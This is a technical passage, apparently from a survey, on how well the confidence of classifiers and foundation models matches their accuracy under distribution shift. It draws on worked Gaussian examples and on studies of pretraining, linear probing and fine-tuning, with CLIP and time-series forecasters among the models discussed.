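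If the labels are noisy, continued training can prevent a head from becoming calibrated. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which features follow a normal distribution, the true class probabilities follow a logistic model, and there are at least as many features as examples. The training data are then separable, although the classes overlap. As training continues, the weights grow without limit and the head's probabilities approach 0 or 1, so their squared distance from the true probabilities stays above a positive constant. Stopping at the right time makes this error vanish as the training set grows. The proof shows that such a time exists, but finding it requires knowing the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

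A penalty on the squared length of the weights has a similar effect to early stopping. Wu and colleagues show that, with matched settings, the two methods give weight vectors at most 45 degrees apart whose lengths differ by a factor of less than 3.5. Lehmann and colleagues used such a penalty for all their linear probes and chose its strength for accuracy. The probes' low ECE on clean data suggests that their logits were about the right size. Under cloud at the highest severity, their ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders. Unlimited logit growth can't explain failures like these in heads that were well calibrated before the shift.

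### Far from the training data

Inputs that differ from the training data might also produce larger logits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a common type of network, built from linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

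Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the input stays in a single region. If the logits there are $Vx + c$, the logits of the enlarged input are

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + c$$

The gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. This result holds for almost every starting input. The proof requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

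Pixel values have a limited range, so real images can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random noise images before ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, every ordinary network they tested still assigned confidence above 0.95 to at least 98.7 percent of them.

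The theorem doesn't directly cover many of the encoders in this field. Transformers use softmax attention and layer normalization, so their logits aren't piecewise linear in the input. A linear head on any encoder still becomes more confident as the encoder's features grow in a fixed direction, but an encoder that normalizes its final features limits how large they can become.

Shifted inputs often produce smaller logits. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifts that included corrupted photographs and sketches of familiar objects. They trained a separate model to distinguish the training data from the test data, and measured the shift by how well it did so. The larger the shift, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant prediction. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the class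 frequencies in the training data, which is the best prediction that ignores the input.

In smaller networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues traced this behaviour to the later layers. Shifted inputs produced features that overlapped less with the directions the next layer's weights responded to most strongly. The input's signal therefore shrank from layer to layer, and the networks' constant offsets increasingly determined the output. The researchers also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to cause errors.

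The two findings are compatible, because Hein and colleagues scaled inputs without limit while Kang and colleagues used corruptions and natural shifts. But smaller logits don't guarantee calibration.

### A model with one feature

A small model can show this exactly. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and the encoder produces a single feature, $z$. In the positive class, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean +2 and variance 1. In the negative class, the mean is −2 and the variance is also 1. By Bayes' rule, the correct logit for the positive class is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

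$$\frac{(z+2)^2 - (z-2)^2}{2} = 4z$$

A head that outputs $4z$ is therefore perfectly calibrated. It predicts the positive class whenever $z$ is above zero. Its accuracy and mean confidence are both $\Phi(2) = 0.977$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Now suppose a shift, such as haze, halves the class means to +1 and −1 but leaves the variance at 1. The classes overlap more, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. The head still outputs $4z$. Its logits are smaller on average, so its mean confidence falls too, but only to about 0.917. The correct logit for the shifted data is

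$$\frac{(z+1)^2 - (z-1)^2}{2} = 2z$$

At $z = 1$, for example, the head's confidence is 0.98, but it should be 0.88. Dividing every logit by a temperature of 2 turns $4z$ into $2z$ and restores calibration. Mean confidence becomes 0.841, which matches the accuracy.

This head's logits were exactly the right size for clean data, and the shift made them smaller, as Kang and colleagues observed in real networks. The head still became overconfident because a feature value of 1 is weaker evidence after the shift than before it.

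A different shift can make the head underconfident. Suppose a corruption halves every feature value. The class means are again +1 and −1, but the standard deviation is now 0.5. Every value keeps its sign, so accuracy remains 0.977. The correct logit is now $8z$, but the head still outputs $4z$, so its mean confidence is only about 0.940.

These two shifts move the class means to the same places but cause opposite calibration errors. The overconfident model has the lower mean confidence, 0.917 compared with 0.940.

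### When a shift causes overconfidence

The same calculation works for any class means $+m$ and $-m$ with a shared standard deviation $s$. The correct logit is $2mz/s^2$. In favour of the true class, it averages $2m^2/s^2$, whereas the head's own logit averages $4m$. The first quantity is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two classes, a standard measure of how much information a feature value carries about which class it came from. The ratio of the two averages is the temperature that restores calibration:

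$$T = \frac{4m}{2m^2/s^2} = \frac{2s^2}{m}$$

The head is overconfident when $T$ is above 1 and underconfident when it's below 1. On clean data, both averages are 8.

| Shift | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Head's average logit | Correct average logit | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($m=2$, $s=1$) | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Means halved ($m=1$, $s=1$) | 0.841 | 0.917 | +0.08 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
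| Noise doubled ($m=2$, $s=2$) | 0.841 | 0.958 | +0.12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Means and noise halved ($m=1$, $s=0.5$) | 0.977 | 0.940 | −0.04 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Means and variance halved ($m=1$, $s\approx0.71$) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Overconfidence appears when a shift removes class information faster than it shrinks the logits. Halving the class means cuts the information to a quarter but the logits only to a half. Doubling the noise removes the same amount of information without shrinking the average logit, so accuracy is the same as when the means are halved, but overconfidence is worse. When the means and the variance both halve, information and logits fall by the same factor, so the head makes more errors but remains perfectly calibrated.

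An encoder can harm calibration under shift if its features barely change when a corruption hides the information the label depends on. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this rigidity keeps the logits, and therefore the confidence, roughly constant in their satellite-pretrained encoders.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* that networks rely on fine image textures as shortcuts and that shifts mostly alter those textures. Sensor noise, for example, could then keep the logits large while information about the class disappears, which fits the rule above.

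When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from some training images to discourage these shortcuts, the networks became underconfident on clean images, and more so with stronger filtering. This may be because, as in the one-feature model, a head trained on weaker evidence learns a smaller slope, which is too cautious when the evidence is strong. In that model, a head using the slope $2z$ on the original clean data would have an accuracy of 0.977 but a mean confidence of only 0.940.

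### What the model leaves out

With many classes, confidence depends on every logit. If one class has a logit of 5 and all the others have a logit of 0, the confidence is 0.94 with ten classes but only 0.13 with a thousand. A corruption can also erase some distinctions between classes and preserve others. Blur, for example, might make two breeds of dog indistinguishable but leave a dog easy to tell from a lorry. The image then loses more information about some pairs of classes than others, so no single temperature is right for all of them.

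Shifts can also move both classes in the same direction. If a new sensor adds 1 to every feature value in the clean model, the class means become 3 and −1, and the correct logit becomes $4(z - 1)$. Accuracy falls to 0.920 and mean confidence to 0.957. Nearly all the overconfidence occurs on inputs from the negative class, which the head now classifies correctly only 84 percent of the time. Dividing the logits can't repair this, because it leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place.

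Test data may contain several shifts at once. If half the inputs come from the shift that halves the means and half from the one that halves both means and noise, the signed gaps partly cancel, leaving only +0.02, even though one group needs a temperature of 2 and the other 0.5. Even a single corruption needs different temperatures as it gets stronger, which is why Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, fit a separate temperature for each level.

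The model also assumes a frozen encoder. In full fine-tuning, minimizing cross-entropy can enlarge the logits by increasing the norms of the features as well as the weights. Fine-tuning can also distort the pretrained features, which changes how much class information they retain when the inputs shift.

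## What pretraining does to calibration

Pretraining shapes the features that the head receives, and in full fine-tuning it also provides the encoder's initial weights. It could therefore affect both a model's calibration on clean data and how quickly that calibration worsens under a shift. Most broad comparisons test fully fine-tuned image classifiers. Many of these use encoders pretrained with labels, so the results may not apply to self-supervised encoders.

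### Early evidence that pretraining helps

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining had benefits that accuracy didn't measure. By then, some researchers doubted that pretraining was useful, because networks trained from scratch for long enough often reached the same accuracy. Hendrycks and his colleagues pretrained a convolutional network on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, using its labels, and then fine-tuned the whole network on smaller datasets. They measured calibration error with a version of ECE whose bins adapt to the data. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the error was 0.103 for a network trained from scratch and 0.025 for the pretrained one. Pretraining also reduced it from 0.029 to 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.070 to 0.029 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes that they had removed from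 the pretraining data.

The pretrained networks were also fine-tuned on the target dataset for only 10 or 20 epochs, while the others trained on it from scratch for 100. Long training keeps enlarging the logits, so part of the improvement may come from the shorter training. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the features on calibration, though this matters little to an engineer, since good initial features make the short run possible. It also didn't measure calibration on shifted test data.

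A companion paper on self-supervision, *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), is easy to misread as evidence about calibration. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels and, in the same run, on detecting whether an image was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which requires no human labels. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.3 to 76.9 percent, while accuracy on clean images rose by less than a percentage point.

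The "uncertainty" in the paper's title refers to detecting images from unfamiliar datasets, where the area under the ROC curve rose from 91.4 to 96.2 percent. Like EER, that area depends only on the order of the scores, and the improved score used both the classifier's probabilities and the error on the rotation task. Neither result shows whether confidence matched accuracy. The accuracy gain on corrupted images would reduce overconfidence only if confidence rose less than accuracy.

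Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, measured ECE under several shifts. However, only their language experiments use self-supervision for pretraining. Their image experiments use it as an additional task during supervised training.

### When the task is far from the pretraining data

An encoder pretrained on everyday photographs might be fine-tuned to classify X-rays. If the training and test X-rays come from the same hospital and scanner, there is no distribution shift between them, but they still differ greatly from the pretraining data. *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* (Mohta and Raffel, 2021) found that pretraining improves calibration less when the pretraining and task domains differ.

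This limits the conclusions that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's experiments support. Their target datasets were small photographs of objects and animals, which have much in common with ImageNet. Pretraining on photographs of places instead made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but photographs of places are still ordinary photographs. One plausible reason for Mohta and Raffel's finding is that an encoder with less suitable features has to learn more from the small labelled set, which makes it more like a network trained from scratch.

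Closeness to the pretraining data doesn't guarantee good calibration when the test inputs shift. Lehmann and colleagues showed this with satellite-pretrained encoders tested on cloudy images.

### Newer and larger image models

The largest of these comparisons covers 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Minderer and colleagues tested them on ImageNet and 78 shifted versions of it, including corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images. They trained or fine-tuned all of the models on ImageNet except CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions and can classify images from class names alone.

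Earlier work had suggested that larger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found only a slight trend of this kind on clean images, and under strong corruption the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones. Two recent families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, stood out for combining high accuracy with low ECE. Their ECE still rose with the severity of corruption, but more slowly than in the other families.

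In BiT, a family of convolutional networks, pretraining on more data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images. After temperature scaling on held-out clean images, a small network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236.

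In a separate experiment, longer pretraining lowered the larger network's error rate from 0.232 to 0.176 but worsened its calibration, raising ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture explains much of the variation in calibration that size and pretraining do not.

The best-calibrated model families in the study all learned from labels, except CLIP, which learned from captions. The study's main evidence on self-supervised pretraining comes from SimCLR, a contrastive method. After temperature scaling, SimCLR models were worse calibrated on clean images than BiT models of the same accuracy. Both families use convolutional ResNets, and the difference remained even when BiT had learned from only 1.3 million images, so a larger labelled dataset can't explain it.

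SimCLR and BiT also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison doesn't show that learning without labels harms calibration. CLIP also had no class labels during pretraining, and it was well calibrated for its accuracy. A family of networks pretrained on social media hashtags, which are noisy labels, was, like SimCLR, worse calibrated for its accuracy than BiT.

### Underconfidence on clean data

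By contrast, more recent image models are often underconfident on clean data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, and all three recent models were underconfident on clean images. The most striking case was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094. If nearly all of that error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 0.77. The ViT in the comparison was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

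Hekler and colleagues then added 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The recent models became less accurate, as expected, but their average ECE fell, while the older models' average ECE rose.

| Model | Pretraining before ImageNet fine-tuning | ECE as corruption increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | Rises |
| Swin Transformer | None | Rises |
| ViT | Labelled images | Rises |
| ConvNeXt | Labelled images | Falls |
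| BEiT | Masked images, then labelled images | Falls |
| EVA | Masked images | Falls |

BEiT and EVA started with masked pretraining, which is self-supervised. ConvNeXt did not, yet its ECE followed the same pattern, so masked pretraining is not necessary for underconfidence on clean data. Large-scale pretraining is also not enough to make ECE fall under corruption, since ViT had it and its ECE did not fall.

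ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, gave a similar result. The ECE of the recent models was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test images, while that of the older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Hekler and colleagues also report a large advantage for the recent models on ImageNet-A, but this comparison is less fair, since ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50, one of the older models, had misclassified them.

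Label smoothing is one possible reason these models start out underconfident. This training method takes a little of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the correct one. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and a thousand classes, the target for the correct class is 0.9001. A network that matched this target exactly would be about 90% confident even on images it always classified correctly.

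Minderer and colleagues had already seen this pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. It was strongly underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell under corruption. They then trained another EfficientNet model with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount of smoothing differed at each severity of corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing lowered the model's confidence without making it respond better to the shift.

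Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularization as possible causes. These factors vary together across their six models, and they didn't test which one was responsible.

### How underconfidence can hide a growing error

The signed calibration gap makes it clear how ECE can fall while a model becomes more overconfident. Let the gap on clean data be $g_0$. If a shift lowers accuracy by $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ and mean confidence by $\Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}$, the new gap is

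$$g = g_0 + (\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{conf}})$$

The term in brackets is the overconfidence that the shift adds. If the model starts with a gap of $-u$, its absolute gap shrinks until the added overconfidence reaches $u$, then grows. The absolute gap stays smaller than on clean data until the added overconfidence reaches $2u$.

Two hypothetical models each have an accuracy of 0.86 on clean data. One has a mean confidence of 0.77, similar to the estimate for ConvNeXt, and the other's is 0.86. As the shift gets stronger, both lose the same amount of accuracy, and their mean confidence falls by half that amount.

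| Accuracy of both models | Underconfident model: confidence | Underconfident model: gap | Calibrated model: confidence | Calibrated model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (clean) | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.80 | +0.06 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.77 | +0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | +0.09 | 0.68 | +0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 | 0.63 | +0.23 |

The shifts add the same amount of overconfidence to both models. But if a study stopped at an accuracy of 0.68 and reported only the absolute gap, one model would appear to become perfectly calibrated under shift while the other got worse. In a real model, ECE would probably stay above zero where the gap crosses zero, because some predictions would still be overconfident and others underconfident.

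Temperature scaling can test this explanation because it removes most of the underconfidence on clean data. If the underconfidence was offsetting the effect of the shift, ECE under a severe shift should be higher after scaling. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling with a temperature fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Similarly, Minderer and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, ECE increased with corruption in every model family, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

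Initial underconfidence only partly explains why the recent models are better calibrated under shift. Hekler and colleagues' reliability diagrams show that the shifts also moved these models less far towards overconfidence than the older ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. After correction on clean data, the recent models still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shifts. They therefore seem to benefit separately from starting underconfident and from moving less under shift. The smaller movement is the better evidence of robustness, although it may partly reflect the recent models' higher accuracy.

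A model that is underconfident on clean inputs sends too many correct answers for review, and it is well calibrated only around one severity of shift. A lower ECE on shifted data than on clean data is therefore a reason to check the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on both.

### The pattern disappears on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to more than 100,000 retinal scans. They trained the new head first and then the whole network, with lower learning rates for the early layers.

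The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. This counts against any general rule that transformers are better calibrated, and suggests that the effect of architecture that Minderer and colleagues found depends on the task.

On the skin-lesion dataset, Hekler and colleagues tested 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, and problems specific to skin photography, such as black corners. ECE rose with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under corruption on ImageNet. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption, and BEiT's increased the least.

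The same pretrained models can therefore respond differently to corruption after fine-tuning on another task. Hekler and colleagues attribute their ImageNet results to how the models were trained, especially the extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than to the architectures. This fits with Mohta and Raffel's finding and matters for anyone choosing an encoder based on ImageNet results. The abstract in the online listing of Hekler and colleagues' paper leaves out the medical experiments and describes the recent models more broadly as foundation models, meaning large pretrained models for general use. Readers who see only that version could easily overestimate how widely the improvement under shift applies.

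### Forecasting models without a new head

Time-series foundation models provide evidence from outside image classification. Their pretraining is self-supervised, since they learn to predict later values from earlier ones in large collections of measurements over time, such as sales or temperatures. In *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models without fine-tuning on six datasets, including blood glucose readings, crime counts and patents.

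A forecast has no predicted class, so ECE doesn't apply. The models instead predict quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay at or below 90 percent of the time. Adler and colleagues compared the promised and actual shares using the probabilistic calibration error:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left|\,q - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[y_t \le \hat{y}_t^{\,q}\right]\right|$$

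Here $Q$ contains the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, $L$ is the number of forecast steps, $y_t$ is the outcome at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t^{\,q}$ is the predicted quantile. The bracketed term is 1 when the outcome is at or below that quantile and 0 otherwise. A perfectly calibrated model has a PCE of zero, and the maximum is 0.5.

The foundation models' PCE was generally near or below 0.05, except on the patent data, where every method did badly. Overall, the foundation models were better calibrated than two standard forecasting methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, even though Adler and colleagues had trained those two on each dataset. On some datasets, the foundation models' PCE stayed near or below 0.05 as far as 64 steps ahead.

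PCE doesn't show the direction of an error, so Adler and colleagues also checked how often outcomes fell inside the predicted ranges. If ranges meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes contain only 70 percent, the model is overconfident. The foundation models were not systematically overconfident or underconfident.

During pretraining, these models learn directly, from a very large amount of data, to produce the probabilities that the test measures. An adapted classifier's probabilities instead come from a new head, which often learns from a small labelled set. Adler and colleagues also fitted the models with several other kinds of prediction head and found that the kind made little difference to calibration. But they trained those heads on a large and varied dataset, so the result is weak evidence about heads trained on a few hundred examples.

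The study also doesn't measure how calibration changes under shift. As far as Adler and colleagues know, most of the test datasets were new to the models, but the study had no matched set of familiar data for comparison. Good calibration on a new dataset is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the same models would stay well calibrated if a sensor became faulty.

### Are pretrained encoders overconfident in general?

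The claim is too broad when applied to clean data. Hekler and colleagues found clear underconfidence in three pretrained image models, two of which had learned partly without labels. The frozen encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested with linear probes had low ECE on clean images. Pretraining also does not seem to cause overconfidence in itself, since Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* points out that these fine-tuned models can still be poorly calibrated in absolute terms.

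Distribution shift usually moves image classifiers toward overconfidence, because it lowers accuracy more than confidence, whether or not the encoder was pretrained with labels. A model that is well calibrated on clean data will then become overconfident. One that starts out underconfident may become well calibrated first or, like ConvNeXt, may never become overconfident.

It is still unclear how much self-supervision contributes to this drift. SimCLR compares poorly with supervised ResNets on clean images, while BEiT and EVA show the same pattern under shift as the supervised ConvNeXt. BEiT also had supervised training between its masked pretraining and fine-tuning, so its results don't isolate the effect of self-supervision. A direct test would be to pretrain the same architecture on the same images with and without labels, adapt both in the same way, and compare how much each one's signed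 gap changes under the same shift.

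## What fine-tuning does to calibration

Full fine-tuning changes the features and the head together, so it can affect confidence in ways that a linear probe cannot. Its effect on accuracy under shift is fairly well understood, but its effect on calibration is less so. Much of the calibration evidence comes from fine-tuned language models and CLIP rather than self-supervised image or speech encoders.

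### From an untrained head to large logits

When full fine-tuning begins, the encoder is already useful but the head is random. In a two-class task, a head with small random weights gives every example a probability of about 0.5 for each class. Gradient descent then changes the head's weights and also pushes each example's features in the direction that lowers the loss. For an example with features $z$, that direction is

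$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = W^{\top}(t - p)$$

where $W$ holds the head's weights, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $t$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The features move towards the head's weight vector for the true class and away from the others. At first those vectors are random, so the encoder's early updates follow largely arbitrary directions. The error $t - p$ is also large at this stage, about 0.5 for each class.

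As the head learns real differences between the classes, the updates become more useful. The model soon classifies most of the training examples correctly, and after that the loss falls mainly because the logits grow. In a linear probe, they can grow only through changes to the head, but in full fine-tuning they can also grow through changes to the features. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder pretrained to predict masked words, on RTE, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The norm of the head's weights rose only from 0.776 to 0.784, so most of the growth in the logits probably came from the features.

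In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT on CIFAR-100. Its ECE on clean validation data reached a minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Language models followed the same pattern. As Llama3-8B learned to answer science questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0 to 93.4 percent between an early and a late stage, but its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. The Llama model was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so calibration can deteriorate even when the original weights don't change.

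### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy under shift with a simplified network, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$, in which the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their targets, the squared loss is $\|XB^{\top}v - Y\|^2$. Its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

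If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so $\nabla_B u = 0$ and the feature $Bu$ stays the same throughout training. Features therefore change only in directions that the training inputs span. With a small labelled set and high-dimensional inputs, many directions lie outside that span.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's features only within the span of the fine-tuning data, and the head adapts to those changes. When a shifted input has a component outside that span, part of its feature vector keeps its pretrained value. The new head no longer fits that part, which causes errors. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

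They also proved that, if the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning from a random head leaves some error on shifted inputs throughout training. To be accurate outside the span, the head has to come close to the ideal head for the pretrained features. A random head usually starts far from it, and the head and encoder change together. By the time the head has moved far enough, the features inside the span have also changed a lot, which causes errors there instead. A linear probe avoids this problem, and with perfect features it has no error on shifted inputs.

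The proof assumes a linear encoder, squared loss and very small training steps, so Kumar and colleagues checked its predictions in real networks. One test used Living-17, in which the training and test images show different kinds of the same animals, such as black bears and brown bears. Fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 on clean images and 0.0167 on shifted ones. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but only 11 percent less, so fine-tuning is far from leaving them unchanged in real encoders.

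A second test supports the theory more strongly. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which should favour fine-tuning if its only problem is training for too long. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3 percent accuracy under shift, compared with 67.1 percent for linear probing. The gap is largest on datasets such as DomainNet, where models train on sketches and are tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Fine-tuning reached 55.5 percent accuracy on DomainNet under the ordinary training procedure, compared with 79.7 percent for linear probing.

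### Why distortion doesn't settle the question of confidence

All of these results concern accuracy. A claim about confidence also requires comparing the model's logits on shifted inputs with the logits that the evidence in those inputs justifies. In a small network of the same kind, distortion can raise or lower confidence.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct logit for the positive class is their sum. The pretrained encoder outputs $x_1 + x_2$ as its only feature, so a head with a weight of 1 gives the correct logit. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero, but there are enough examples to learn the effect of $x_1$ perfectly. Fine-tuning adjusts the head's weight $v$ and the encoder's weight $b$ on $x_1$ until $vb = 1$. The encoder's weight on $x_2$ receives no gradient and stays at 1, so the final logit is $x_1 + vx_2$.

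With very small training steps, $v^2 - b^2$ stays constant, so the head's starting weight determines the final value of $v$. The last column shows the model's probability for the positive class on a shifted input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$. The correct probability is 0.95.

| Head's starting weight | Final $v$ | Final $b$ | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from a linear probe) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
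| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.996 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 0.004 |

All four models give identical probabilities on the training distribution. On shifted inputs with $x_1 = 0$, the first three still predict the same classes, but one is calibrated, one is underconfident and one is overconfident. The fourth confidently predicts the wrong class.

New heads usually start with small weights, which in this example leads to underconfidence. A real encoder has many features and layers, so the example doesn't establish which outcome is typical, but it shows that feature distortion alone isn't enough to explain overconfidence.

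### Training the head first

Fine-tuning changes the encoder less if the head is initialized from a linear probe. In the example above, the probe already fits the training data, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning does not change the encoder. Kumar and colleagues proved the same result for their linear network with perfect pretrained features, where fine-tuning after probing keeps the error under shift at zero. On Living-17, the features moved 0.0011 on clean images and 0.0009 on shifted ones when probing came first, less than a tenth as far as they did without probing.

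Tomihari and Sato identified a second reason why the features move less. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training by assuming that the outputs change linearly with the weights. Under this approximation, doubling the head's weights doubles how far the features move in each step but quadruples the effect on the logits, so the network can reach the same logits with half as much feature movement. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, by factors from 0.1 to 100, larger factors almost always led to smaller feature changes.

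Linear probing gives the head very large weights because it can lower the loss only by changing the head. In RoBERTa on RTE, probing increased the norm of the head's weights from 0.78 to 31, and later fine-tuning did not change it. Tomihari and Sato argue that the large norm protects the features but can make the model overconfident. They measured calibration on clean RTE data for full fine-tuning and LoRA, each with and without probing first.

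| Method | Head norm | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.212 | 0.531 | 0.051 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 31 | 0.217 | 0.640 | 0.055 |
| LoRA | 1.2 | 0.119 | 0.250 | 0.062 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 31 | 0.181 | 0.405 | 0.057 |

The LoRA results fit their argument, but the full fine-tuning results barely do, since ECE was almost the same with a head 40 times as large. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin did increase, but this is weak evidence because the RTE test set has only 277 examples spread over 15 bins.

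The norm of the head's weights is a poor guide to confidence because the size of the logits also depends on the features. RoBERTa's pretrained features for different RTE examples point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. A head may need large weights to separate them, even if its logits are not extreme. Full fine-tuning can instead spread the features apart, which can make the model just as overconfident with a small head.

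### Frozen and fine-tuned CLIP under shift

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) measures how fine-tuning on ImageNet affects CLIP's calibration under shift. The baseline is zero-shot CLIP, which keeps its encoder frozen and uses text descriptions of the classes instead of a trained head. The accuracy and ECE under shift given below are averages over five test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs of objects in unusual positions.

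| Method | ViT-B/16: clean ECE | ViT-B/16: shifted ECE | ViT-B/16: shifted accuracy | ResNet-50: shifted ECE | ViT-L/14: shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.057 | 0.074 | 58.4% | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.088 | 0.219 | 57.5% | 0.280 | 0.204 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 0.051 | 0.147 | 59.9% | 0.327 | 0.252 |

Full fine-tuning raised the ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 68.3 to 81.5 percent. Under shift, its accuracy stayed about the same, but its ECE tripled. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the fine-tuned model's mean confidence on shifted images was about 0.79, while the zero-shot model's was at most 0.66. Fine-tuning made the model more confident on ImageNet, where it was now right more often, and much of that added confidence extended to shifted images, where its accuracy had not improved.

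Probing before fine-tuning improved calibration in the ViT-B/16 but worsened it in the other two models. It also slightly reduced their accuracy under shift, whereas Kumar and colleagues found an average improvement. Starting from a probed head therefore doesn't reliably protect calibration, even though it limits feature distortion in simple networks.

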